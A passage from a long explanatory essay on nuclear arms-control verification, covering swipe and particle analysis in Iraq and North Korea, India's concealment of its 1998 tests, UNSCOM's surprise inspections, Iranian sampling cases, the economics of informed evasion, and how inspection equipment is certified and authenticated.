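*Bulk analysis* measures a whole sample at once and gives an average. *Particle analysis* measures single grains picked out under a microscope, which is more expensive but gives more detail. If a swipe holds 1,000 uranium grains of equal size, 999 of them natural and one 90% uranium-235, bulk analysis gives an average of about 0.8% uranium-235, barely above the natural level. Measuring each grain separately reveals the one that is weapons-grade.

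### The routine that Iraq had learned to satisfy

Iraq had been a party to the NPT since 1969. Twice a year, IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre south of Baghdad, to check the material that Iraq had declared. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, former inspectors recall that they could enter only four locations in a complex of hundreds of buildings. They remember visiting in April and November, so Iraq could use even the inspected buildings for something else in between.

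These weaknesses were publicly known. In *Testimony from a former safeguards inspector* (1981), the inspector complained of prior notice and limited authority, and noted that only Soviet and Hungarian nationals had inspected Iraq since 1976. Israel bombed the Osirak reactor at Tuwaitha in June 1981. Four months later, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Deception Activities*, the physicist Jaffar Dhia Jaffar reportedly persuaded Saddam Hussein that Iraq could stay in the NPT and pursue a secret weapons programme without serious difficulty.

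Events over the next decade proved him right. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992), describe one evasion at Tuwaitha. Iraq's Soviet reactor came with a model fuel bundle meant only for display. The Iraqis put real fuel in it, irradiated it, and secretly separated about 3 grams of plutonium. Davis and Kay both served on the 1991 inspection teams, and Kay led three of them.

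Iraq's main hope of building a bomb was *electromagnetic isotope separation* (EMIS). In machines called calutrons, a strong magnet bends a beam of uranium ions, and the lighter uranium-235 follows a tighter curve than uranium-238, so separate collectors can catch the two isotopes. The United States had used calutrons in the Manhattan Project, its wartime bomb programme, and later abandoned them as inefficient. Iraq began with unclassified data from that project, yet inspectors missed its EMIS work for most of a decade. Davis and Kay call it a major intelligence error that national agencies, the IAEA and independent experts all overlooked EMIS.

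Iraq built its main EMIS plant at Tarmiya, 45 kilometres north of Baghdad, and prepared it for the observers it expected. To avoid attention from satellites, it buried the power line and left out the usual fences and air defences, relying instead on a military exclusion zone around the area. It ordered the magnets' huge iron cores from Europe as rough castings and finished them in Iraq, so that the order would look ordinary. A facility for recovering uranium from used calutron parts had triple filters, reportedly to keep traces from reaching the outside air. The filters suggest that Iraq had considered the possibility of air or soil sampling around the plant. It had less reason to expect inspectors to take wipe samples from the floor inside, because under the old routine no inspector would have entered the plant.

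### The summer of 1991

UN Security Council Resolution 687, adopted on 3 April 1991 as a condition of the Gulf War ceasefire, let inspectors go anywhere in Iraq at any time and use any technology they found useful. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that the first team arrived in mid-May and found Tuwaitha bombed and stripped. After the bombing, somebody had wrecked some of the buildings further and scattered debris from elsewhere to hide their former use.

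Tarmiya was empty too, but the team noticed a huge electrical supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets. Iraq said that the site made transformers, but making transformers would not have needed so much power. Demetrius Perricos, who led the team, recalls in the PNNL interviews that a veteran of the American calutron plant at Oak Ridge sorted the team's photographs into two piles in Vienna. One pile showed a large hall that he thought was for enriching uranium to about 5%, and the other showed a smaller hall that he thought was for enriching it further.

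Two other pieces of evidence arrived at about the same time. An Iraqi electrical engineer fled the country and described a huge EMIS project he said he had worked on. Reconnaissance photographs showed that Iraqis had dug up large buried discs near Tuwaitha immediately after the inspectors left.

The second team looked for the discs, which turned out to be calutron magnets. On 23 June it tried to enter a military site at Abu Ghraib, but Iraq kept it out for three days, then showed it an empty compound. On 28 June it arrived without notice at another site, near Fallujah. Guards again refused entry, but inspectors who had climbed a water tower saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Their colleagues drove around the compound and photographed the cargo. Iraqi security men fired shots and searched them, but the inspectors kept the film.

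All earlier attempts had given Iraq at least six hours' notice. Davis and Kay believe the visit to Fallujah was the first zero-notice on-site inspection in history. The next day, the Los Angeles Times (1991) quoted an American official who had no doubt that Iraq had salvaged calutron machinery. On 7 July Iraq declared its enrichment programme.

### What the dust contributed

The swipes from Iraq contained uranium that matched no declared material. They also contained extremely depleted uranium, which, according to the IAEA, only electromagnetic separation could have produced. Most other enrichment plants work in many small steps, and their operators usually stop while the waste still contains 0.2% or 0.3% uranium-235, because extracting more is not worth the cost. An electromagnetic separator, or calutron, sorts the ions in a single pass, so very little uranium-235 ends up in the collector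 for uranium-238.

Iraq said that Tarmiya had produced about 600 grams of enriched uranium, at an average of 4%. A picogram is one part in 600 trillion of that amount. The Iraqis had removed the machines and the paperwork, which was a sensible precaution against inspectors who would look around and take photographs, but it did very little to remove dust.

Accounts differ on how much the dust samples helped inspectors in Iraq. The Office of Technology Assessment writes that the analyses "played a key part in demolishing Iraq's cover stories". Jacques Baute, who later directed the IAEA's work on Iraq, says in the PNNL interviews that swipes from Tarmiya forced the Iraqis to admit what the site was for. In the same interviews Rich Hooper, an inspector who later managed the programme that made swipes routine, calls their importance in Iraq "limited in a way". He says swipes revealed nuclear material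 at places where Iraq had denied having any, and later linked equipment dug up in the desert to the buildings it came from.

Hooper's view fits the dates better. By the end of June, the engineer's testimony and the photographs had already shown that Iraq had calutrons. The swipes made it much harder for Iraq to keep lying about what it had done in each building, but the inspectors would probably have uncovered the EMIS programme without them.

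The evidence is thin for an often repeated story that particles from the clothing of Western hostages gave the first sign of Iraq's calutrons. Iraq held the hostages near nuclear sites before the war and released them in December 1990. In 1991 an unnamed American official told journalists that particles taken from hostages had shown calutron activity, but that nobody considered them conclusive until more direct information arrived. The official did not specify clothing, and officials would not say whether the particles included the telltale depleted uranium. Davis and Kay credit the engineer and do not mention hostages. During the war, analysts still thought Tarmiya might be a centrifuge or missile plant, so any warning from the hostages had not led them to the main site. The story may be true, but it is unconfirmed, so it cannot count as a proven success for trace analysis.

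Very little of the evidence against Iraq came from a technique that was secret in the strict sense:

| Evidence | What Iraq could have known about it |
|---|---|
| Power supply and layout at Tarmiya | Published: the basic facts about calutrons were public, though most experts had overlooked them |
| Reconnaissance photographs | Known but underestimated: Iraq hid its power line from the air, yet moved the magnets in the open |
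| The engineer's testimony | Secret, but a human source and not a technique |
| The visit to Fallujah | Iraq knew of the right to visit, but not the date or place |
| Swipes | Known in outline but underestimated |

The visit to Fallujah was the most productive surprise, and it needed no unfamiliar technique. Iraq had accepted Resolution 687 and knew that inspectors could turn up anywhere, but it did not get a few hours' warning. Inspectors can withhold that warning repeatedly, as with any hidden draw.

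Particle analysis comes closest to a secret method. Hooper had worked on its statistics at Hanford, an American nuclear site, well before 1991, and the IAEA first borrowed the technique from a member state. Iraq knew that traces could reveal a plant, but it may well not have known how much a laboratory could learn from a single particle.

### North Korea's plutonium

Swipes mattered more in North Korea. The country's safeguards agreement came into force in 1992 and required it to declare all its nuclear material. It declared a small amount of plutonium, which Perricos remembers as "a few grams", though published histories usually put the figure at about 90 grams, separated in 1990. North Korea said all of it came from one *reprocessing campaign*, a single run of dissolving used reactor fuel and extracting the plutonium.

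The inspectors asked whether they could take swipes in the building where this had happened, and North Korea agreed, though it had no obligation to. The laboratories then checked the story in two ways.

One check used the plutonium's isotopic composition. In a reactor, uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239. The longer the fuel stays in the reactor, the more of this plutonium absorbs further neutrons and becomes plutonium-240 and then plutonium-241. The isotope ratios therefore show how the fuel was used. If all the plutonium comes from one campaign on one batch of fuel, the product and the traces left in the waste should have matching ratios.

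The other check was the date of separation, which works as follows:

1. Reprocessing separates plutonium from other elements, including americium. Freshly separated plutonium contains almost no americium.
2. Plutonium-241 then decays into americium-241, with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Americium-241 has a half-life of about 432 years, so it accumulates.
3. The laboratory measures $R$, the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241.
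4. It calculates the time $t$ since separation from

$$R(t)=\frac{\lambda_P}{\lambda_P-\lambda_A}\left(e^{(\lambda_P-\lambda_A)t}-1\right),$$

where $\lambda_P$ and $\lambda_A$ are the decay rates of plutonium-241 and americium-241, each equal to $\ln 2$ divided by the half-life.

After one year $R$ is about 5%, after two years 10% and after three years 16%. Even a grain of plutonium oxide one micrometre across, which weighs about 6 picograms, contains enough atoms to measure $R$. If one plutonium atom in 200 is plutonium-241, a year of decay produces around three million atoms of americium in the grain.

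The method overestimates the plutonium's age if the plant's chemists leave some americium in it. If a sample mixes plutonium from several campaigns, a bulk measurement gives an average age that may match none of them. Particle analysis largely avoids this problem, because a single grain usually comes from one batch.

According to Hooper, the particles from the area where North Korea finished its plutonium appeared to come from separations at three different times. They also included plutonium whose composition did not match anything North Korea had declared. Perricos adds that the declared product did not match the waste. Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, compared the two to a pair of gloves that don't fit.

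The findings on age and composition support each other. North Korea could have explained several ages by saying that it had purified the same plutonium more than once, since each purification removes the americium and restarts the measured age from zero. But purification does not change the ratios between plutonium isotopes, so it cannot account for plutonium of an undeclared composition.

The samples could not show how much plutonium was missing, because a grain has the same age and composition whether it comes from 10 grams or 10 kilograms. To estimate the amount, the IAEA needed to examine the waste. Satellite images showed that North Korea had covered a suspected waste site with earth and planted trees on it. In 1993 the IAEA used its right to ask for a special inspection. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. Kelley (2023) writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*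 that the IAEA has been reluctant to use this right, with only two exceptions in about fifty years, North Korea and a minor case in Romania in 1992.

The technique was not secret here either. Any nuclear chemist could have looked up the half-lives, and North Korea watched the inspectors take the swipes, but it underestimated the laboratories. Perricos explains that the IAEA's abilities had grown so quickly because of Iraq that the Agency had not had time to report what the new analyses could do. The surprise was accidental and came from a delay of a year or so between acquiring the capability and describing it.

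North Korea's ignorance of the technique mattered for a different reason than Iraq's. Iraq could not lawfully refuse the swipes, so knowing more would only have helped it remove traces. North Korea could have refused, but it underestimated the technique and gave the inspectors access they could not have demanded.

### How far two successes can be generalised

Both cases support the claim that a cheater cannot clean up for a test it does not foresee. Iraq worked hard to deceive satellites and visitors but did not remove the dust. In both cases, detection also required that the evidence survive ordinary cleaning and that the inspectors get into the building. If Iraq had used a process that left no residue, or if North Korea had kept the inspectors out, better laboratories would not have helped.

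Two successes are also weak evidence of how often unfamiliar methods work, because failures rarely enter the record. An inspector whose secret test finds nothing cannot tell whether the state is honest or has beaten the test. An agency that discovers a miss has good reason not to publish it, since the details would help future cheaters. If inspectors tried secret methods on ten cheating states and caught two, the public record would contain the same two successes as if only two states had cheated and inspectors had caught both.

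Iraq is unusual because its defeat in war revealed many earlier failures. American reconnaissance had watched the country using systems whose exact capabilities were secret, but did not identify a calutron plant that was under construction for years. ISIS, an American institute that studies nuclear programmes, reports that even the postwar inspectors, who had unlimited rights, learned of a crash programme Iraq had launched in 1990 to exploit its safeguarded highly enriched uranium only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in August 1995.

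## What happens once the technique is known

Later governments could read about what swipe samples had revealed in Iraq and North Korea, so the IAEA could not count on surprising them the same way.

India, Iraq and Iran each learned how outsiders were watching them and had time to react. India used what it learned to hide preparations for its 1998 nuclear tests. Through much of the 1990s, Iraq tried to find out where UN inspectors would go next so it could empty the buildings before they arrived. Iran had months to prepare a workshop before inspectors took swipe samples there in 2003, but the inspectors still found enriched uranium.

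### The photograph of Pokhran

India set off its first nuclear device in 1974 at Pokhran, in the Thar Desert. It never joined the NPT, which it considered discriminatory, so another test would not violate the treaty, and the United States had no right to send inspectors. American agencies could only watch from outside, mainly by satellite.

In late 1995 analysts saw signs that India was preparing a second test. Declassified documents edited by Burr (2013) show how hard the satellite pictures were to read, and include an email describing the evidence as "clear as mud". Analysts followed the cables that would carry measurements from a device at the bottom of a shaft. One day a thick cable seemed to have turned into two thinner ones joined together. Two days later the cables looked different again, perhaps because the satellite had taken the picture from another angle.

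The American government acted on it anyway. In mid-December, Ambassador Frank Wisner met A. N. Varma, principal secretary to Prime Minister Narasimha Rao, showed him a satellite photograph of the site and warned that a test would backfire. The State Department wanted to keep the matter private, but the New York Times printed the story on 15 December, and India did not test.

Opinions differ on how much the photograph achieved. David Jeremiah, a retired admiral who later reviewed the CIA's work on India, told a press conference he thought the disclosures had probably averted a test (CIA, 1998). The State Department's intelligence bureau had suggested in January 1996 that Rao might never have meant to test. Its analyst wrote that it would be "vintage Rao" to let the scientists prepare without authorising them to finish, and Burr thinks that is what happened.

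Either way, India had learned something, because a photograph like that shows roughly how sharp the pictures are, and an ambassador who explains it also reveals which objects the analysts consider suspicious.

### What India hid in 1998

The Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party took office in March 1998 after promising to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". On 11 May India set off three nuclear devices at Pokhran, and American intelligence gave no warning.

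*Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* (Clark, 2021) gives the most detailed account of the concealment. Crews worked at night and returned heavy equipment to its old parking place by dawn, so that each day's picture looked like the last. They hung camouflage nets over the shafts and covered the cables with sand and local plants. Scientists travelled to the site in small groups under false identities, and wore army fatigues there to pass for maintenance troops when seen from above. On the radio, the crews used code names such as "Taj Mahal" for the shafts.

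Clark also reports that India supposedly drew the satellites away from Pokhran by moving extra equipment to a missile range on its east coast to make a minor test there look like a major one. Jeremiah told reporters he wouldn't give that story much credence.

Indian officials also denied that a test was coming. Diamond reports in *India able to evade satellites* that a State Department spokesman cited 20 recent high-level contacts in which Indians had said there were no immediate plans to test. Some of these officials may have been sincere, since Jeremiah found evidence that parts of the Indian leadership did not know about the plans.

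### How much the disclosure mattered

According to Clark, the 1995 protest gave India an excellent understanding of the signs American analysts looked for, and India then prepared its tests without producing any of them. People who examined the failure at the time were more cautious. Best (1998), in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, a report for the US Congress, writes only that the protest "may have" given India some insight. Jeremiah agreed that India had avoided signs it may have known the Americans valued, but he thought the disclosures had probably cost the United States only "a little bit". When asked how much of the surprise was due to American failure and how much to Indian success, he answered "about equal".

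The best evidence against blaming the photograph for the 1998 failure is that American intelligence also missed India's 1974 test, twenty-one years before Wisner showed the photograph. In *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, Richelson (2006) finds the official explanations for the two failures strikingly similar. The 1974 review cited India's low priority as a target and poor communication between agencies, and Jeremiah made much the same complaints in 1998.

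India could also have worked out the satellites' timetable without American help. Hobbyists had tracked spy satellites with binoculars and stopwatches for decades and published the orbits. A week after the tests, Thomson (1998) used such data in *India evaded sypsats?* to list every pass of five American satellites over Pokhran. The list has gaps of three to nearly eight hours, usually two a day. The explosions of 11 May fell in one of these gaps, about two and a half hours before the next pass.

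That timing could easily be luck, even though it looks deliberate. The long gaps make up almost half of the period in Thomson's list, so a test at a random hour had a nearly even chance of falling in one. The gaps matter more for the weeks of preparation, when crews could have used them to move people and machinery at leisure.

A shortage of analysts probably did as much damage as concealment. American satellites routinely photographed Pokhran, but the CIA had only one analyst regularly assigned to it. Jeremiah's review later put ten analysts on the material for about five days, and with hindsight they could piece together signs that something might be going on. One person would have needed ten weeks for the same work, and the new government had been in office for only about seven when India tested. Jeremiah also warned against reading too much into the exercise, because similar activity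 had gone on at Pokhran for much of the decade without a test.

The political signs were clearer. The BJP's leader, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, had authorised test preparations during his brief first government in 1996, and a few months later he asked Wisner what would happen if India started underground tests. In April 1998, Pakistan's prime minister wrote to President Clinton to warn that India was pressing ahead with its nuclear policy. Fair (2005), in *Learning to Think the Unthinkable*, argues that after all this the tests should have been at most a tactical surprise, with only the date in doubt. Jeremiah thought officials had assumed that the BJP, like American politicians, would drop an awkward promise once in office.

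A defender of Clark's view would probably reply that even if these failures explain why nobody looked hard, there was little to see because of the disclosure. Without the photograph, India would still have known about the satellites, but it might not have known to bury the cables. It would have learned some of that from the newspaper story anyway. The disclosure probably made India's concealment more efficient, but it was probably a smaller cause of the surprise than inattention.

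The disclosure was harmful only because India had to do so little in response. Night shifts, nets and tidy parking are easy for a government that is about to become an open nuclear power. The explosions were much harder to hide, and seismic stations abroad recorded those of 11 May, using a technique that every country understands. A state can avoid seismic detection by making its explosion very small, but this also limits what it learns from the test. India said that it carried out two more tests on 13 May, and according to Burr, no station outside the country registered them.

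### UNSCOM and its surprise visits

In Iraq, the inspectors had far greater rights and could go anywhere without notice. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) was responsible for finding and eliminating Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme.

*Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (Tucker, 1996) describes a typical surprise visit, based on Tucker's experience as an UNSCOM inspector. The team first studied a site map based on aerial photographs, then took a roundabout route so that its Iraqi escorts would not guess the destination until the last moment. On arrival, inspectors usually told the workers to stay where they were, and helicopters hovered over the perimeter to watch for anyone removing equipment.

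Governments supplied much of the information on which sites to inspect. UNSCOM sent Iraq's declarations to about 60 countries for comment, and some pointed out sites that Iraq had left off. American satellite photographs were so secret that only the chairman's office and the chief inspectors could see them, and UNSCOM could not keep copies. The United States therefore lent UNSCOM a U-2 spy plane from September 1991. UNSCOM named the places to photograph and kept the film.

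The early visits produced a great deal. Tucker writes that after 1992 inspectors repeatedly raided suspect buildings and found nothing, partly because Iraq had ways to learn where they were going. Iraqi agents bugged hotel rooms and offices, tapped telephones, listened to UN radio traffic and placed spies in UNSCOM's Baghdad organisation. Tucker repeats a German magazine's account that Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, met UNSCOM's chairman after defecting in August 1995 and recognised the chairman's interpreter as one of his own agents.

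Iraq received some of its warning officially. Inspectors needed helicopters to reach distant sites, and Iraq insisted on 15 hours' notice of flights so that its air defences would not fire on them. UNSCOM tried to hide the target by declaring a large block of airspace, but this was of limited help because Iraq knew which buildings in the block held anything forbidden and could spend the 15 hours clearing them.

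A leaked destination did more damage than it would have if the targets had been drawn at random. Most were chosen from intelligence, so a leak could also expose a source.

UNSCOM was slow to respond. Tucker attributes this partly to the culture of the United Nations, which encourages people to share information freely. UNSCOM eventually set up secure rooms, restricted its reports and gave inspectors radio call signs in place of names.

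Besides leaks, some of the raids after 1992 may also have found empty buildings because nothing was left to find. A successor body, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), inspected Iraq in 2002 and 2003. Its *Observations and Lessons Learned* records that Iraq had destroyed many of its missiles and chemical and biological weapons on its own, along with the paperwork. Tucker, writing in 1996, could not have known how often this was why raids found nothing.

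### What Iraq could not clear away

Iraq studied techniques as well as timetables. The United States had shared satellite pictures with Iraq during the Iran-Iraq War in the 1980s, and Iraqi officials learned far more about American reconnaissance from them than India could have learned from one photograph. At nuclear sites, Iraqis poured concrete over telltale features and painted floors to defeat sampling. Two weeks before the first biological inspection in August 1991, they tore down buildings at the Salman Pak laboratory, bulldozed the ground and covered it with fresh earth.

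Documents were even easier to destroy. In March 1996 Iraq kept inspectors out of a ministry building in Baghdad for 18 hours. When the team got inside, it found a burning incinerator, and UNSCOM's deputy chairman admitted that any incriminating documents had probably been destroyed.

Iraq had much more trouble with evidence it couldn't destroy, such as the records of its foreign suppliers. Suppliers told UNSCOM that in 1988 alone Iraq had imported nearly 39 tons of growth medium, a nutrient mixture for culturing bacteria. Inspectors could account for only 22 tons. Iraq said that the other 17 had gone to four regional clinics for diagnosing patients, and that all four had burned down in riots. But Iraqi hospitals had used less than 200 kilograms a year, so 17 tons would have lasted them at least 85 years.

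UNSCOM got more out of outside records once it stopped telling Iraq everything it had learned from them. At first, Iraq adjusted each new declaration to admit what UNSCOM had revealed and no more, and its declarations gradually came to resemble Western intelligence assessments. After UNSCOM began holding information back, Iraq found it harder to judge which lies were safe. The technique of comparing declarations with outside records was obvious to everybody, and the only secret was the contents of UNSCOM's file, which grew with each new supplier's record.

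Open monitoring also seems to have worked. UNSCOM put video cameras in dozens of factories and tracked Iraq's imports of sensitive goods, with Iraq's knowledge. UNMOVIC reports that Iraq hid some forbidden missile projects in 1992 and 1993, stopped them once the monitoring system was fully running, and resumed forbidden missile work only between 1999 and 2002, when the inspectors were gone. Hussein Kamel and other senior Iraqis said in interviews that the inspections had deterred them. UNMOVIC had an interest in this conclusion, but the dates support it.

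### The spying controversy

UNSCOM's dependence on governments did it serious harm. In its early years it had no regular budget. According to UNMOVIC, governments lent and paid almost all of its headquarters staff and inspectors, and its best pictures came from an American aircraft. Iraq argued that the inspectors were collecting data for hostile purposes, and for a time it banned Americans from the teams.

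Some of that suspicion gained support in January 1999, when the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Inspectors can legitimately use intercepted radio traffic to learn how a state moves evidence out of their way. But the same recordings can help an air force choose targets, and American and British aircraft had bombed Iraq in December 1998, just after the inspectors left.

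UNMOVIC writes of a "strong perception" that UNSCOM was compromised and under American influence, but does not rule on the allegations. It concludes that an inspectorate must be independent and be seen as independent. The press reports helped make it impossible for UNSCOM to return, though they did not cause its departure, since they came out after the inspectors had left. UNMOVIC replaced UNSCOM in 1999, and no UN weapons inspections of the kind UNSCOM had run took place in Iraq until late 2002.

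The new body, UNMOVIC, hired its staff on UN contracts. According to the Washington Institute's *Nuclear Arms Inspections in Iraq* (2002), only the chairman and the officer in charge of intelligence received incoming intelligence, and UNMOVIC passed none of it to governments. Independence from governments had a drawback, because many of them had lent UNSCOM their best experts for free.

### Swipes at Kalaye Electric

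Iran faced a technique that it could have read about in a library. The Office of Technology Assessment had described environmental sampling in detail in 1995, eight years before the IAEA asked to take swipes at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran. Iran admitted that it had made parts there for centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, but said that it had used no nuclear material. The Agency's reports to its board in June, August and November 2003 give the sequence:

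1. In February, the IAEA asked to visit the workshop and take samples.
2. In March, Iran let inspectors see part of the workshop, and in May all of it, but it refused to allow samples.
3. In August, Iran allowed samples. The inspectors noticed considerable changes to the building since March, and the Agency warned that these might affect the results. Iran said that it was turning a storage area into a laboratory.
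4. The samples nevertheless contained particles of both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that did not match Iran's declared material.
5. In October, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas between 1999 and 2002.

Iran knew the technique and which building inspectors wanted to sample, and it had about six months to prepare, but the swipe samples still contradicted its account. The building work, whatever its purpose, did not remove the particles.

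Iran said the highly enriched particles had arrived on second-hand parts from abroad, and in September 2005 the IAEA judged that the evidence tended to support this for most of them. Even so, the particles were hard to reconcile with Iran's original claim that it had developed its centrifuges by itself.

### Razed sites

A state that cannot clean a building of nuclear traces can demolish it. Lavizan-Shian, in Tehran, had housed a physics research centre with links to the defence ministry. Commercial satellite pictures show buildings there in August 2003 and bare ground by March 2004. Iran said the site had gone back to the city after a land dispute. Inspectors took soil and plant samples in June 2004, and the laboratories found no nuclear material in them. In November the IAEA noted that the demolition would have made any such material very difficult to detect.

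The samples cannot show whether this was a successful evasion or there was no uranium in the soil to begin with. Leaving inspectors uncertain may be all a state needs. But the demolition was visible from space, and it made Lavizan-Shian one of the most suspicious places in Iran.

Demolishing a site does not always remove the evidence. The IAEA reported in 2020 that Iran had torn down most of the buildings at another undeclared site, later identified as Varamin, in 2004. Inspectors took samples there sixteen years later and still found particles of processed uranium.

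### The cost of informed evasion

India, Iraq and Iran all knew how they were being watched, but they were not equally successful at evading detection. This suggests that knowing the method makes little difference on its own. More depends on how much a state must sacrifice to defeat a check it fully understands. It may have to spend money and time, destroy buildings, and risk somebody noticing the clean-up.

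A small calculation shows when this cost is high enough. Let $g$ be the state's gain from a successful violation and $b$ its penalty if caught. Let $c$ be the cost of evasion, and $q$ the chance that the check catches the state even so. An informed state expects to profit from cheating and evading only if

$$c < g(1-q)-bq .$$

If $g$ and $b$ are both 1 and $q$ is 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.6. Evasion therefore has to cost more than 60% of what the violation is worth, but it does not have to be impossible.

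Suppose also that the check catches 90% of violators who take no precautions, and that a state unaware of the check sees no other risk in cheating. The results are as follows:

| | State does not know the check | State knows the check |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion is cheap ($c=0.1$) | Cheats, caught 90% of the time | Cheats and evades, caught 20% of the time |
| Evasion is expensive ($c=0.7$) | Cheats, caught 90% of the time | Complies |

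Disclosure cuts the detection rate from 90% to 20% in the top row, so secrecy helps the inspector a great deal there. In the bottom row, secrecy does harm, because publishing the method would have prevented a violation that the inspector now has to catch.

Searches for documents and satellite surveillance of test preparations at Pokhran belong in the top row. The sales records of foreign companies and swipes taken inside a working building are close to the bottom row. A method's position also depends on $g$. For a state that badly wants a bomb, demolishing a few buildings is a small sacrifice, so a check that would deter a minor violation may not deter a major one.

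The methods in the top row do not stay secret for long, because making an accusation tends to reveal how the evidence was obtained. The United States used its pictures of Pokhran once, which may have delayed a test by more than two years, but it then faced a better-informed opponent. Jeremiah concluded that an agency that has disclosed one set of signs must start looking for others.

An inspector can also raise $c$ openly. The long gaps in Thomson's list gave India several hours at a time to move equipment, and more satellites would have shortened the gaps whether or not India knew the orbits. Johnston and Warner recommend having a team try to defeat a device. The inspector can use these attempts to estimate $c$ by recording how long the team takes and what it has to destroy.

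## Why on-site equipment must be open to both sides

An agency can keep the sharpness of its satellite pictures secret, because a satellite needs nobody's permission to pass overhead. According to SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, the Kennedy administration stopped officials in 1961 from discussing American photographic satellites, and the silence lasted until President Carter broke it in 1978. But inspectors who want to carry an instrument into a missile base, or bury one in foreign soil, need the consent of the inspected state, which engineers in this field call the *host*. A host will not admit an instrument without knowing what is inside it.

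The host worries that inspection equipment will be used to spy on it. This worry is reasonable even if the equipment does exactly what its owner claims, because measurements needed to verify a treaty are often useful for war planning too. SIPRI gives the example of telemetry, the readings that a missile transmits during a test flight. Analysts need telemetry to work out how heavy a load the missile can carry, which the SALT II treaty of 1979 limited, but it also helps them estimate the missile's accuracy, which the treaty did not limit. Soviet negotiators held that verification should collect only what a treaty required. According to SIPRI, the Soviet view was that checking military activities without disarmament was tantamount to espionage. In the mid-1970s, after Soviet spies learned how much American satellites could pick up, the Soviet Union began encrypting its telemetry.

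A radiation detector that measures gamma-ray energies finely enough to confirm that a container in a weapons store holds plutonium can also reveal which isotopes are present. Its makers could also add a microphone or a hidden memory chip without affecting its declared function.

### What the treaties require

The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this by having member states approve a list of equipment. Its *Annex on Implementation and Verification* defines "approved equipment" as the devices and instruments that inspectors need for their duties and that the Technical Secretariat, the permanent staff of the treaty's organisation, has certified. The Secretariat keeps the equipment in its own custody, calibrates it and protects it against alteration.

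The host may examine the inspectors' equipment at the point of entry while they watch. It may reject any item that does not match its description on the list or that lacks the Secretariat's certifying documents and markings. In exchange, the host may not otherwise refuse approved equipment that the Secretariat considers necessary.

The American and Soviet missile treaties set a stricter test than chemical weapons inspections, in which the host only compares an instrument with a description. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the host's escorts examined the inspectors' equipment every time it entered the country, and both sides had to be satisfied that it could not do anything unconnected with the inspection. If an item failed, the escorts impounded it until the team went home. Between visits, the equipment stayed in a store that neither side could open alone.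 START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, used much the same procedure.

Simple instruments pass that test most easily. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, reports that inspectors used hand-held neutron detectors under the INF, START I and 2010 New START treaties to confirm that objects the host had declared non-nuclear were non-nuclear. A detector that only counts neutrons reveals little sensitive information, and an escort can learn how it works in an afternoon.

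The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* describes as not on track to enter into force, combines a list of approved inspection equipment with limits on its use. Member states would approve the equipment for on-site inspections, the treaty's Secretariat would certify and seal it, and the host could check it on arrival and exclude uncertified items. To protect its secrets, the host could also restrict radiation measurements to whether the types and energies relevant to the inspection are present, so a detector may have to show less than it can measure.

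Approval matters even more because approved equipment is hard for anyone else to search. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* gives inspectors' equipment and papers privileges and immunities as they cross other countries. Without a strict definition of approved equipment, a state could ship almost anything under that protection.

The host often runs the permanent monitoring stations set up under the test-ban treaty, so here the Secretariat, rather than the host, has reason to be suspicious. The treaty text published by the Department of Justice Canada requires the host to let the Secretariat enter a station to check the equipment and communication links, and requires both sides to follow agreed rules on security and authentication.

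### Certification and authentication

Of the two checks, *certification* satisfies the host that a piece of equipment leaks no secrets, and *authentication* satisfies the inspector that its readings are genuine. Both are difficult because one side has to supply the device. The host suspects a hidden transmitter in a device the inspector supplies, and the inspector suspects that a device from the host will show a pass whatever is in front of it. Monitoring devices attached to AI chips would raise the same suspicions.

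Warhead dismantlement is the hardest case. Ifft points out that it reverses the START problem, because inspectors must establish that an object *is* a nuclear warhead, not just a lump of radioactive material. They must do this without learning how the warhead works. If they come from countries without nuclear weapons, giving them design information would violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Ifft describes two approaches. Under the *attributes* approach, the two sides agree on properties that every warhead should have, such as a minimum mass of weapons-grade plutonium, and test whether the object has them. Under the *templates* approach, they compare measurements of the object with those of a real warhead of the same type. A host could satisfy a loose list of attributes with a suitable piece of plutonium that had never been in a weapon. A template is harder to satisfy, but someone has to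 obtain a genuine warhead for the comparison and guard the data from it.

Either approach can use an *information barrier*, a device that takes the sensitive measurement, stores nothing, and shows only a red or green light. Johnston and Warner say such a device must work reliably, must not release classified information, and must produce results that convince the inspectors even if the host builds, controls and operates it, as is likely. They think engineers can meet the first two requirements, but doubt that anyone can meet the third.

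Inspectors can at least reduce the risk by choosing among copies. Suppose that the host builds 20 identical barriers. The inspectors pick one at random for use and take ten others home to dismantle, which costs the host no secrets because those copies have never been near a warhead. If the host rigs all 20, the inspectors find out. If it rigs one, there is only a 5% chance that this copy goes into use. Rigging two is no better, because the chance that one goes into use while the other escapes dismantling is

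$$\frac{2}{20}\times\frac{9}{19}\approx 4.7\% ,$$

and the figure keeps falling as the host rigs more copies.

A larger sample does not help if the people who check it would miss the tampering, because the host can then rig all 20 copies without being caught. The same is true of forged segments of a computing record.

### A seismometer in foreign soil

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, found the clearest solution to part of this problem. Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, was working on systems to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests. One proposal was to bury seismometers in the other side's territory, close enough to record explosions too small for distant stations to detect.

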